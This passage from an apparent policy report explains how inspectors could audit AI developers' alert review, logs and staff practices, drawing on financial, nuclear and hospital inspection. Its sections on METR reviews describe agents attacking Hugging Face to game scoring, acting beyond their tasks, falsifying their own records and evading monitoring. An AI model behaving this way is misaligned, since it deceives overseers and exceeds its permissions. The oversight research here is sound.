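If the failure rate is 5%, the probability that a sample of 59 records contains no failures is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An inspector who finds 59 clean records can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% at the same confidence takes 29 clean records, since 0.9^29 is 4.7%. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out, which gives 60 and 30 for these two cases.

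Financial auditors use similar thresholds. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control, and does not test it in any other way, might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less. An auditor with other evidence, such as from observation or questioning staff, might accept 10% or more.

Those rates look lenient for serious alerts about AI agents. Five per cent of 1,200 is 60 alerts, so an inspector could find 59 clean records even if dozens of alerts were badly reviewed. The PCAOB notes that a missed control often does no harm in accounting, since a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. Most badly reviewed alerts are probably harmless too, but one could concern an agent that is breaking out of its test environment.

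Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. By the formula, inspectors need 299 clean records to rule out a failure rate of 1%. If reviewers had wrongly closed twelve of the 1,200 alerts (1%), a random sample of 59 would miss all twelve about 55% of the time.

The inspector can improve the chance of finding failures by considering where they are likely. The PCAOB allows auditors to divide cases into similar groups and sample each one separately. If the twelve bad reviews all came from a three-day holiday weekend with 39 alerts, a random sample of 59 from the whole quarter would include about two alerts from that weekend. A random sample of ten alerts from that weekend would include at least one bad review about 99% of the time. An inspector who takes extra cases from nights and holidays should report those results separately, because they don't represent the whole quarter.

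One failure in a sample of 59 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 5% to about 8%. If the failure is an alert that nobody reviewed, it also shows that the developer broke its promise to review every alert. A sample with no failures can only put an upper limit on the share of alerts that went unreviewed.

If the file for a sampled alert is missing, the inspector shouldn't just draw another alert. In its guidance on checking account balances, the PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if they counted missing items as errors. They should also consider what the missing items imply about the integrity of managers or employees. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, tells auditors to draw a replacement when their test doesn't apply to the chosen item. A replacement would be appropriate for a duplicate alert that staff had properly cancelled,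 but not for an alert whose file had disappeared.

### Alerts that never reached the list

The sampling formula applies only to the list from which the inspector draws, which auditors call the population. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, repeats the standard definition of the population as the data that the auditor both samples from and wants to draw conclusions about. At the invented developer, these could easily be different sets of data, because the inspector wants to know about all serious alerts but draws the sample from the official queue.

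Suppose again that a filter dropped 300 serious alerts before they reached the queue, so the true total was 1,500. The inspector draws 59 alerts from the 1,200 in the queue, finds nothing wrong and reports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. But nobody reviewed the 300 dropped alerts, so the true rate is at least 20%. The inspector could read all 1,200 queued alerts and still get a false pass, because the dropped alerts had no chance of selection.

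Accountants have long dealt with the same problem. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find items missing from a company's books by sampling the items in them. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from the shipping documents that staff produce when goods leave, and check that each shipment appears in the sales records.

At an AI developer, a system log that records events before they are filtered serves the same purpose as the shipping document. The inspector asks for every event that the first stage of monitoring graded as serious between July and September, then checks the identifiers against those in the queue. If the log contains 1,500 events and the queue 1,200, staff have to explain the difference. Some of it may be legitimate, for example if the filter removed duplicates.

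When identifiers change between systems and a full match is impractical, the inspector can draw events at random from the log and trace each one forward to a reviewer and a decision. If a fifth of the events never reached the queue, a sample of 29 would miss the gap only about once in 650 attempts. Small gaps, like other rare failures, are harder to find by sampling.

A log from the monitoring software can't include agents that the software never watched. For example, OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To find a gap like that, an inspector would need either a list of every agent session from the system that launches them or records of computing use. Brundage and colleagues call the latter "compute accounting" and recommend it for detecting undisclosed training runs and AI systems that auditors haven't assessed. They say that it is technically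 difficult and that less intensive audits will probably have to trust a company's claims about its computing use.

A log is independent only if the people under inspection can't edit it, so one kept by a separate infrastructure team is better than one kept by the monitoring team. AI agents may also tamper with the log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. The inspector should therefore ask which agents and employees can write to the log or delete from it.

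Records can also be lost without any dishonesty. Gomez and colleagues wrote an illustrative audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had removed key data on an incident before anyone investigated it. They suggest keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, but even that might be too short. If an inspector arrived at the invented developer on 2 November, a 90-day log would go back only to 4 August, so most of the evidence for July and early August would already be deleted or about to be. The inspector could avoid this by asking the developer, when giving notice of the visit, to suspend deletion.

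If a developer refuses access to the log because it contains details of unreleased models, the inspector should report the total of 1,200 alerts as unchecked. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. They also concede that even an audit that lasts months and uses internal documents and interviews can miss problems in systems the auditors did not sample.

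### Complete records of careless work

Records can be complete even when the work behind them was careless. Suppose all 59 sampled alerts have a reviewer's name, a time within the deadline, a decision and a written reason, and in 51 the reason is "benign, expected behaviour". The reviewers may have been right every time, or they may have pasted in the phrase without reading the alerts. All 59 records would pass a check for completeness in either case.

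The inspector can also get a hint from other data. The system may record how long each alert stayed open on the reviewer's screen, perhaps 40 seconds for a typical alert, and whether the reviewer also opened the full history of the agent's actions.

A walkthrough helps explain such a figure. The inspector picks one of the 59 alerts and asks the employee who closed it to review it again on the same screen. The agent's history takes two minutes to load, and the employee then spends ten minutes working out why the agent had asked for a password. If most alerts are like this one, reviewers can't have been doing the same work in 40 seconds.

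According to guidance from AICPA (2017), the American accountants' professional body, walkthroughs can also include examining evidence and reperformance, in which the inspector independently does the work again. For the alerts, a specialist adviser could review the 59 cases without seeing the original decisions. If the adviser would have escalated four that the staff closed as harmless, the inspector can discuss those decisions with the people who made them. Some may be reasonable differences of opinion. Without this expertise, the inspector could read every file and still not recognise a bad decision, a danger that PCAOB also describes in financial audits.

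The weakness of a walkthrough is that people take more care when an inspector is watching. An employee who spends twelve minutes on an alert in front of the inspector has shown that he can review one properly. The inspector needs the ordinary records to find out whether he usually does, so the 40-second figure is more informative than the demonstration. It also helps if the inspector picks an old alert from a busy shift, since the developer, if allowed to choose, would probably offer a recent case that went well.

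The inspector should ask the employee how the alert got its grade and who would have handled it next if the reviewer had escalated it. People often mention steps that nobody wrote down. The employee might say, for instance, that a script closes repeat alerts overnight so that the morning shift can keep up. The inspector could then search the log for every alert the script closed and check whether the developer counted those as reviewed by a person.

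## What do staff interviews and specialist advisers add?

Staff know about many habits and pressures that nobody writes down, such as using a script to close repeat alerts overnight, and interviews are the main way to learn about them. Inspectors need a specialist adviser to judge some of what staff describe.

### What staff know that records leave out

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, has guidance from April 2025 on interviewing staff at plants whose poor performance has prompted an inspection. The guidance distinguishes written policies from norms, the unwritten rules for how people do things, and warns that the two may not match.

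At the invented developer, busy reviewers might skip an agent's slow-loading history and read only the summary. They might also routinely message the research team before stopping an agent, although the written procedure lets them stop it at once. Perhaps nobody told them to hurry, but if the head of monitoring praises a short queue at every Monday meeting, they can infer that she wants reviews done quickly.

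The NRC suggests that its assessors ask staff whether they have ever been unable to follow a procedure as written, what they did about it and what their supervisor told them to do. Assessors can also ask whether staff have the authority to stop work, whether they used it or considered using it in the past year, and how colleagues and managers reacted. No log would show that a reviewer considered stopping an agent but left it running, so an inspector can learn about it only by asking.

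Staff may also tell outside reviewers about compliance problems that they never shared with senior management, as research cited by Homewood and colleagues suggests.

Interviews are a poor source of numbers, though, and the inspector should take those from the logs.

### Choosing the interviewees

If the head of monitoring picks the interviewees, the inspector will probably meet the people who are best at reciting the rules. The NRC picks focus group participants at random. Its assessors check that the people who turn up are the ones they selected, and question any substitutes. If a supervisor appears in a group of ordinary staff, the assessors ask the supervisor to leave and offer a separate meeting.

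An inspector at an AI developer would need a full staff list, including contractors, to do the same. OpenAI's current terms allow its embedded assessors less than this, because the company approves the staff they may speak to.

The NRC estimates that assessors need to interview about 10% of a workforce to understand its problems. At a developer with 600 staff, that would mean 60 interviews. The percentage is less helpful for small teams. If the invented developer has twelve alert reviewers, 10% is about one person, so the inspector should interview all twelve. Interviewing everyone also gives the reviewers some protection, because their managers can't tell who asked to speak.

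The sample should include junior and night staff, because they do much of the routine work when nobody senior is around. A head of monitoring usually knows how the system should work but may not have closed an alert herself for a year. Night staff are easy to miss if inspectors keep office hours. The NRC suggests interviewing people who can't leave their posts, such as control room operators, one or two at a time. An inspector could likewise interview the weekend reviewer on shift at two on a Sunday morning.

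Random selection will miss some people with something to say. The NRC therefore has its assessors tell everyone on site how to contact them.

### Running the interviews

An employee is unlikely to describe a shortcut in front of the manager who tolerates it. A company lawyer's presence has much the same effect, because the lawyer doesn't represent the employee. Developers have trade secrets to protect, but their lawyers can brief staff beforehand and check the draft report for leaks afterwards without hearing who said what.

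Interviews work better when the inspector asks about a recent case before asking about the rule. If the inspector opens with "What is the rule for serious alerts?", a reviewer will recite it and may then feel bound to describe a case that fits. If the inspector first asks what happened at each step of the last alert the reviewer closed, the reviewer is more likely to describe the actual work. The inspector can ask about the rule at the end, when any difference between the rule and the reviewer's account will be obvious to both of them.

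Group interviews are quicker than individual ones, and people in a group remind one another of details. The NRC allows 90 to 120 minutes for each group interview. But it warns that a few people may dominate and others may feel pressure to agree, and it advises against groups for sensitive topics. A group would be fine for learning how the shifts work, but inspectors should ask about batch closures in private.

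The NRC also wants at least two assessors to gather information independently from each part of the organisation. If each assessor hears from a different reviewer about messaging the research team first, it's less likely that one interviewer suggested the idea.

Some established reviews interview staff on much gentler terms. In an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission, experts assembled by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) review a nuclear plant at its operator's request. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) say that reviewers arrange with their contacts at the plant whom they will interview and when, and explain that they are not there to collect personal opinions or complaints. Reviewers don't record names, but the guidelines acknowledge that the interviews are not anonymous and that nervous interviewees may give poorer information. These terms are sensible for a visit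 meant to help the plant, but they would suit a compliance review badly, because a complaint may be the first sign that a developer isn't following its own procedures.

### Three accounts of the same alert queue

Suppose that the inspector at the invented developer asks three people the same questions, separately, and gets these answers.

| Question | Head of monitoring | Weekday reviewer | Weekend reviewer |
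|---|---|---|---|
| What did you do with the last serious alert you handled? | I don't handle them myself, but reviewers read the agent's full history. | I read the history. It took about ten minutes. | I read the summary. The history is too slow to load. |
| What happens when the queue gets too long? | A timer pages a backup reviewer after 20 hours. | I've been paged as backup twice this quarter. | We close the repeats together so that the timer doesn't go off. |
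| When did you last stop an agent, or think about it? | Any reviewer can stop any agent at any time. | In August. The research team lost a night's work, and my manager asked me to message them first next time. | In September. Nobody on the research team answered, so I left it running. |

The head of monitoring may well be telling the truth as she knows it. She is describing the system as designed, and the weekday reviewer's first two answers fit her description.

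The weekend reviewer's second answer changes how the inspector should read the paging log. A weekend without pages could mean that staff were closing alerts to keep the pager quiet, rather than keeping up with the queue as it first appeared.

The answers about stopping agents are more worrying. The written procedure gives reviewers the power to stop an agent, but after one complaint they now ask permission first, and at weekends there may be nobody to ask. An inspector who only tested the stop command could find that it worked perfectly and still miss this problem.

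An interview answer needs confirmation before it counts as a finding. The NRC tells its assessors not to rely on information from a single interviewee unless other sources confirm it. Inspectors don't always take such care. *How hospital survey teams function* (Boyd, Ross and colleagues, 2018) quotes an employee of an inspected English hospital who complained that the report repeated a staff claim about missing training, which nobody had checked against the training records.

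At the invented developer, the inspector could look for the manager's August message, the September alert about the agent that kept running, and alerts closed in batches. The inspector should request the batch closures for every shift, because a request for weekends alone would point to the person who talked.

When accounts conflict and no record exists, the inspector should report the disagreement, with the number of people on each side, and leave the question open.

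### Why staff hold back

The weekend reviewer in this example was unusually frank. Homewood and colleagues collect evidence on several causes of self-censorship, mostly from general research on auditing and whistleblowing. They don't measure how often staff at AI companies hold back, or test which remedies work there.

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious cause. Homewood and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, on employees' worries about how managers or peers will treat them if they speak up. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff trust to be anonymous, and strong whistleblower protection. California's protection for staff who go to the attorney general may not cover an employee who talks only to a privately hired inspector, so the inspection contract should explicitly forbid retaliation.

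The NRC promises interviewees that, as far as possible, it won't attribute statements to individuals. It tells focus groups that it will destroy its records of who took part, and that it expects nobody to suffer for cooperating. It also warns them that describing an event that involved only one person may identify that person. This seriously limits confidentiality in small teams. If only two people work weekends, a sentence in the report about the weekend shift effectively identifies them. The inspector can reduce this risk by reporting the batch closures from the log and leaving out the interview that pointed to them.

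Homewood and colleagues also cite Lee's finding that some people stay quiet because they expect nothing to change. An inspector can help by telling staff what the team found and returning later to check whether the company fixed any problems.

Shared financial interests can give staff a reason to protect one another. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Balafoutas and colleagues, which found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They point out that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward at an AI developer. If a bad inspection report might delay a release, a reviewer who mentions the batch closures could cost every colleague money.

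They suggest paying bonuses for compliance and imposing penalties for breaches. This could backfire, because a bonus that depends on passing the inspection gives the whole team another reason not to report problems. It would be better to reward people who do report them.

An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may think answering an inspector would breach it. The company may fear that an interview will prove it knew about a danger and did nothing, which could help someone sue it for negligence. Homewood and colleagues want managers to explain exactly what the agreements cover and what staff should share with reviewers. A signed notice that names the inspectors and releases staff to answer them would settle most doubts about confidentiality. But the company would be just as liable for what the inspectors learn, so its lawyers will probably still advise staff to be careful.

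### Specialist advisers in England's hospital inspections

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and other care services, has long combined its own inspectors with outside experts. According to the CQC, a member of its staff leads each inspection team, which includes specialist professional advisers such as doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The CQC chooses these advisers to fit the service and any concerns it already has. Where appropriate, it adds "experts by experience", who have received care or known someone who has.

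When the commission piloted this model in 2013 and 2014, Boyd and colleagues observed it and interviewed and surveyed the people involved. Teams of 30 to 50 people typically spent two to four days on site. They split into small groups, each led by a CQC inspector and covering one service, such as emergency care. The groups interviewed staff and patients, watched work and read records, and met regularly to compare findings. Some members volunteered for unannounced visits in the evening or at weekends.

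Many team members valued the mix of skills, but in a minority of groups, inspectors and clinicians clashed over whose judgement should count. One doctor described a team of 65 with only six consultants (senior hospital doctors). The consultants felt that the others were overlooking high-quality services, and they talked of disowning the inspection if the interim grade stood. Some inspectors felt that the commission undervalued their skill at inspecting.

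The advisers' training was usually half a day of presentations just before the visit, and few advisers were very confident about taking notes and recording evidence. Suitable people were scarce, so the commission sometimes seemed to recruit whoever was available. One team leader knew that a member was "a doctor, or somebody was a nurse", but not the person's specialism. These were pilot inspections, and the commission later changed its recruitment and training.

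An AI inspection could easily repeat these mistakes. An expert on AI agents with no inspection experience may form a sound opinion but record no evidence for it. The lead inspector should know each adviser's exact specialism before assigning work, and the team should agree beforehand who decides what. It seems reasonable for the adviser to decide whether an alert was dangerous and for the inspector to decide whether the company kept its promise. If they disagree, the report can include both opinions.

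Leaving the experts out would be worse. In a later review of the CQC's restructuring, staff said the commission had lost credibility because people with social care backgrounds were inspecting hospitals without having worked in one. An AI developer's engineers would probably also dismiss an inspector who had never seen an agent's log.

The choice of experts can also introduce bias. HSJ's *CQC to fight 'risk of bias' against private providers* reports that the commission once tried to recruit more advisers from private health care to guard against bias when it assessed private providers. To assess how hospitals are led, it uses board members from hospital organisations it has rated good or outstanding, according to the CQC's *Information for Executive Reviewers and well-led Specialist Advisors*. A senior safety manager from another AI developer could help inspectors in a similar way, if the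 inspected company agreed to admit a competitor's employee.

### How nuclear plants review one another

Nuclear operators let other operators review their plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began voluntary peer reviews with a pilot in 1991 and now requires its members to host them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each review team comes from outside the member's organisation. After the Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer review*. WANO also reviews company headquarters to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants.

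OSART missions work similarly but have a longer preparation period. The operator requests a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, through its national regulator or another government body. About a year before the visit, the team's leaders spend three days at the plant explaining their methods and training its staff to use them. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team a package of information at least a month before the mission starts.

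Two IAEA staff lead each OSART team, which has up to 16 external reviewers and up to three observers from plants that expect their own mission, according to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*. Reviewers need at least ten years of nuclear experience and at least five years as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. Nobody from the host country may be on the team.

An IAEA OSART mission to a nuclear plant lasts about two and a half weeks. After training, an entrance meeting and a tour of the plant, reviewers interview staff and observe work until the end of the second week (IAEA, *What happens during an OSART mission*). They also read documents, but the IAEA gives priority to watching people work. An inspector at an AI developer could do the same by spending whole shifts beside the staff who review alerts.

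Each afternoon, reviewers discuss the day's facts with their contacts at the plant and try to agree on them. A senior member of the plant's staff also attends the team's daily meetings. This catches misunderstandings early but also shows the plant where the team is looking. Inspectors at an AI developer could confirm facts with the company each day but keep the next day's interview list private.

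A smaller team returns 12 to 18 months later to check progress. By then, plants had resolved over 95% of issues or were making satisfactory progress on them, according to the IAEA's own analysis (World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*). This is good evidence that operators act on what reviewers tell them, but the figure doesn't measure how many problems the reviewers missed.

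Peer reviewers also take what they learn back to their own plants. Before a review of the South Ukraine plant, a deputy chief engineer who had served on a review elsewhere explained to colleagues what the visiting team would expect. He told a WANO newsletter that they "worked hard to prepare". It is hard to say how much of this preparation made the plant safer rather than just making the visit go better.

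### How often do inspectors agree?

An inspector's verdict is worth less if another inspector would have reached a different one from the same evidence. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, tested whether members of the CQC's pilot teams would agree with one another. They gave 286 people ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports. For each extract, people rated the service on a four-point scale from inadequate to outstanding and chose which of five headings, such as safety or leadership, it belonged under.

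The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They also used the individual answers to simulate groups that decide by majority vote.

| | Individuals | Simulated groups of five (95% confidence interval) |
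|---|---|---|
| Rating | about 0.79 | 0.85 (0.57 to 0.95) |
| Heading | about 0.34 | 0.55 (0.33 to 0.75) |

People agreed fairly well on how good a service was, but much less on which heading it came under. Agreement on the ratings also varied between extracts. For one extract, 93% of people chose "good", but for another they split almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement". Profession explained little of the variation, and people with more experience of inspecting did not reliably agree more with each other.

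The wide confidence intervals reflect the small number of extracts. The groups were also simulated, so their members didn't talk to each other as they would in real groups. Boyd and colleagues think discussion helps, although they saw some discussions push people further apart. Everyone read the same extracts, so the study leaves out the disagreements that arise when inspectors collect different evidence.

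The weak agreement on headings is awkward for a compliance review, which reports on each commitment separately. Two inspectors might agree that the weekend shift handled alerts badly but record it as a breach of different commitments, or one might treat it as a matter of adequacy rather than compliance and record no breach. A written list of what counts as a failure of each control would help.

A shared list of criteria might not be enough to make inspectors agree, however. Boyd and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which nursing home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria. In another study, inspectors using a highly structured form still disagreed about what each criterion meant. But in Australia, two teams that assessed the same large teaching hospital agreed closely, apparently because they applied the standards consistently. An AI inspection team could test its own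 consistency in a trial run, with members grading the same ten alerts separately, comparing their answers and clarifying the list before the inspection begins.

Expert advisers disagree too. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* covers 20 English hospitals and includes second opinions on almost 800 patient records. Its reviewers judged individual case files, as an adviser would judge individual alerts, and generally agreed poorly on single records. Averages over 50 records from a hospital were much more reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out.

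The researchers estimated this with the Spearman-Brown formula. If one judgement has reliability *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of *k* judgements has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For example, if *r* were 0.2, the average of 50 judgements would have a reliability of 10/10.8, or about 0.93.

The overall failure rate that an adviser finds in the 59 sampled alerts could therefore be fairly trustworthy even if many of the individual verdicts are debatable. But the formula assumes that errors are unrelated. If a single adviser reads all 59 alerts and is too lenient throughout, the leniency won't cancel out. An average also doesn't help with a single alert that might be an agent breaking out of its test environment. At least two advisers should read an alert like that separately before they discuss it.

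### Which specialists an AI inspection needs

To inspect the alert queue, the team would need someone who understands how AI agents behave and can tell a harmless request for a password from a suspicious one. It would also need a security engineer to check who can alter the logs, an auditor to draw the samples, and a skilled interviewer. A review of the developer's biological safeguards would also require a biologist. No single kind of firm is likely to have all these people.

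Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do compliance reviews. These include the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), which audit nearly all large companies, and evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They also include AI audit firms, which mostly check companies that use AI in their products.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
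|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security auditors | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These grades are judgements from 2025, not measurements. METR, one of the organisations behind the paper, is also included in the comparison. Evaluators have since worked inside AI developers, but mainly on technical questions, so the low grade for compliance reviews may still be fair.

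The grades are a good reason to combine firms. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation for a fairly ambitious review, and with subject experts for the most thorough one. The developer could hire each firm separately, hire them as a group, or hire one firm that subcontracts the rest. Contracts with several firms cost more to set up, and the firms may blame one another if the review misses something. Having one lead firm sign the report would reduce that risk.

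Law firms do not stand out in the table, but their staff are practised at interviewing witnesses, and in many places attorney-client privilege can protect what they learn. Privilege might encourage a nervous company to let its staff speak freely. But it could also help the company keep the findings from the public, which would defeat much of the purpose of the inspection.

### Why independent experts are scarce

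Evaluation organisations have the rarest skill in the table, but Homewood and colleagues note that they are small. Their staff are already in demand for other work. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI alone takes six people, and the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose would need more people. Charnock and colleagues also expect that a single organisation will sometimes lack all the expertise needed, so several would have to share the work.

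Requiring reviewers to be independent limits the choice further. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to avoid reviewers who sell them other services, such as model evaluations. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out many of the evaluation organisations that the paper recommends as partners, since developers already use them to test models. Security firms can have similar conflicts. Mandiant, one of the paper's examples, belongs to Google, which develops frontier models.

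The nuclear industry's solution of borrowing experts from other operators would be hard to copy in AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, they compete fiercely, and an engineer on loan from one of them would see a rival's unreleased work. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks and cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets. But a cooling-off period that keeps engineers from returning to well-paid jobs would discourage many of them from taking part.

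OSART's requirements for reviewers would be even harder to meet. Hardly anyone has ten years of experience with frontier AI, let alone five years managing the people who monitor AI agents. Since most of the leading developers are American, a ban on reviewers from the host country would exclude many of the best candidates. AI inspections would probably have to use advisers with shorter careers and closer ties to the industry than nuclear reviews do, and publish those ties next to the advisers' names.

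## What have on-site reviews at AI developers found so far?

Outside evaluators appear to have published two on-site reviews at AI developers by early December 2026, both led by METR. In March, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, a team of three investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. METR has also reviewed developers through documents, data and interviews. None of these reviews was designed to check whether staff follow a written safety procedure, so they are better evidence of how outsiders can work inside a developer than of whether developers keep their promises.

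### Three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring

Charnock and colleagues report that METR's evaluator spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. A similar attack at the invented developer might reveal that some harmful actions never raise an alert, but not that the weekend shift closes alerts in batches.

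Anthropic agreed to host the evaluator, so it knew about the work in advance. This notice probably mattered less than it would in an inspection of staff routines, since a company can't hide flaws it hasn't discovered.

One person tested only part of the system, so a longer or broader attack might well have found more weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

### Six days at OpenAI

The reviewers at OpenAI were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for their analysis.

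They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part in the attack, what the agents were trying to do and whether they concealed it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. It also chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the team back for two days in early August and another two in mid-August because the first sets of data left too many gaps.

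The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. In its first draft, the team wrote that it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data were.

On the second visit, the team found a way to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. The agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and the team had a copy of it. The team drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the agents responsible for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

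An inspector would make the same kind of check by tracing events from a system log to the official alert queue. In this review, the check led OpenAI to search for every agent that had used the main board during the incident. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team drew another 100 messages and this time matched 99 of them to an agent in the set.

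METR concludes that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one miss in 100, the missing share could still be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. Some transcripts also lacked part of an agent's activity, so METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

### What the extra days revealed

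The team reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and the team found none that tried to alert a human.

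The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, affecting about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. All the falsified entries the team found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account would have left out the falsification.

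Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The team noticed no deliberate deception by its analysis agents but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

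The team couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

### What the investigation left out

This was an investigation into the cause of an incident, and it covered only part of the cause. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that a thorough investigation of this kind should answer. The agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good the company's own investigation was.

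OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after the security incident of 5 July, and by the next day agents in the new tests were communicating without permission again. A compliance reviewer would have wanted to know who approved the restart, what OpenAI's procedures required that person to check, and whether the checks took place. The team's terms didn't let it assess any of this.

The team relied largely on OpenAI's word for the days before the restart. It saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected service and erased the messages stored there. OpenAI attested that the team was missing no critical steps from the preceding days.

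OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the team's private report contained more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the published text.

The team also discloses that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but I expect the influence to show more in the report's emphasis and tone than in its facts, which makes it hard for readers to correct for.

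### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more developers in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which included a questionnaire to the companies. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February.

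This assessment measured risk, so a company could do well without having kept every promise in its framework. A questionnaire also lets a company see all the questions in advance and gives it time to agree on the answers. It is useful for comparing what four companies say about their practices, but it doesn't confirm their answers.

### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

METR's longest review of a single developer began as a study of the speed of AI development. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of the models' progress and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR calls this a "high-access" assessment. McCandlish said it was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September.

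The work took 11 weeks, and METR published the results on 5 November. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

In interviews and informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This estimate is of individual output, so it doesn't contradict the figure for the company's rate of progress.

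Readers can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

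Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had much less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published two weeks earlier. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, yet it redacted nothing. The contrast is probably because evaluators who see more secrets include more that the company will want to remove. Deeper access can therefore produce a better-informed conclusion that outsiders are less able to verify.

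### A disagreement over Anthropic's own threshold

The review that comes closest to addressing a compliance question is a by-product of the 11-week assessment. It covers the section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI systems will automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

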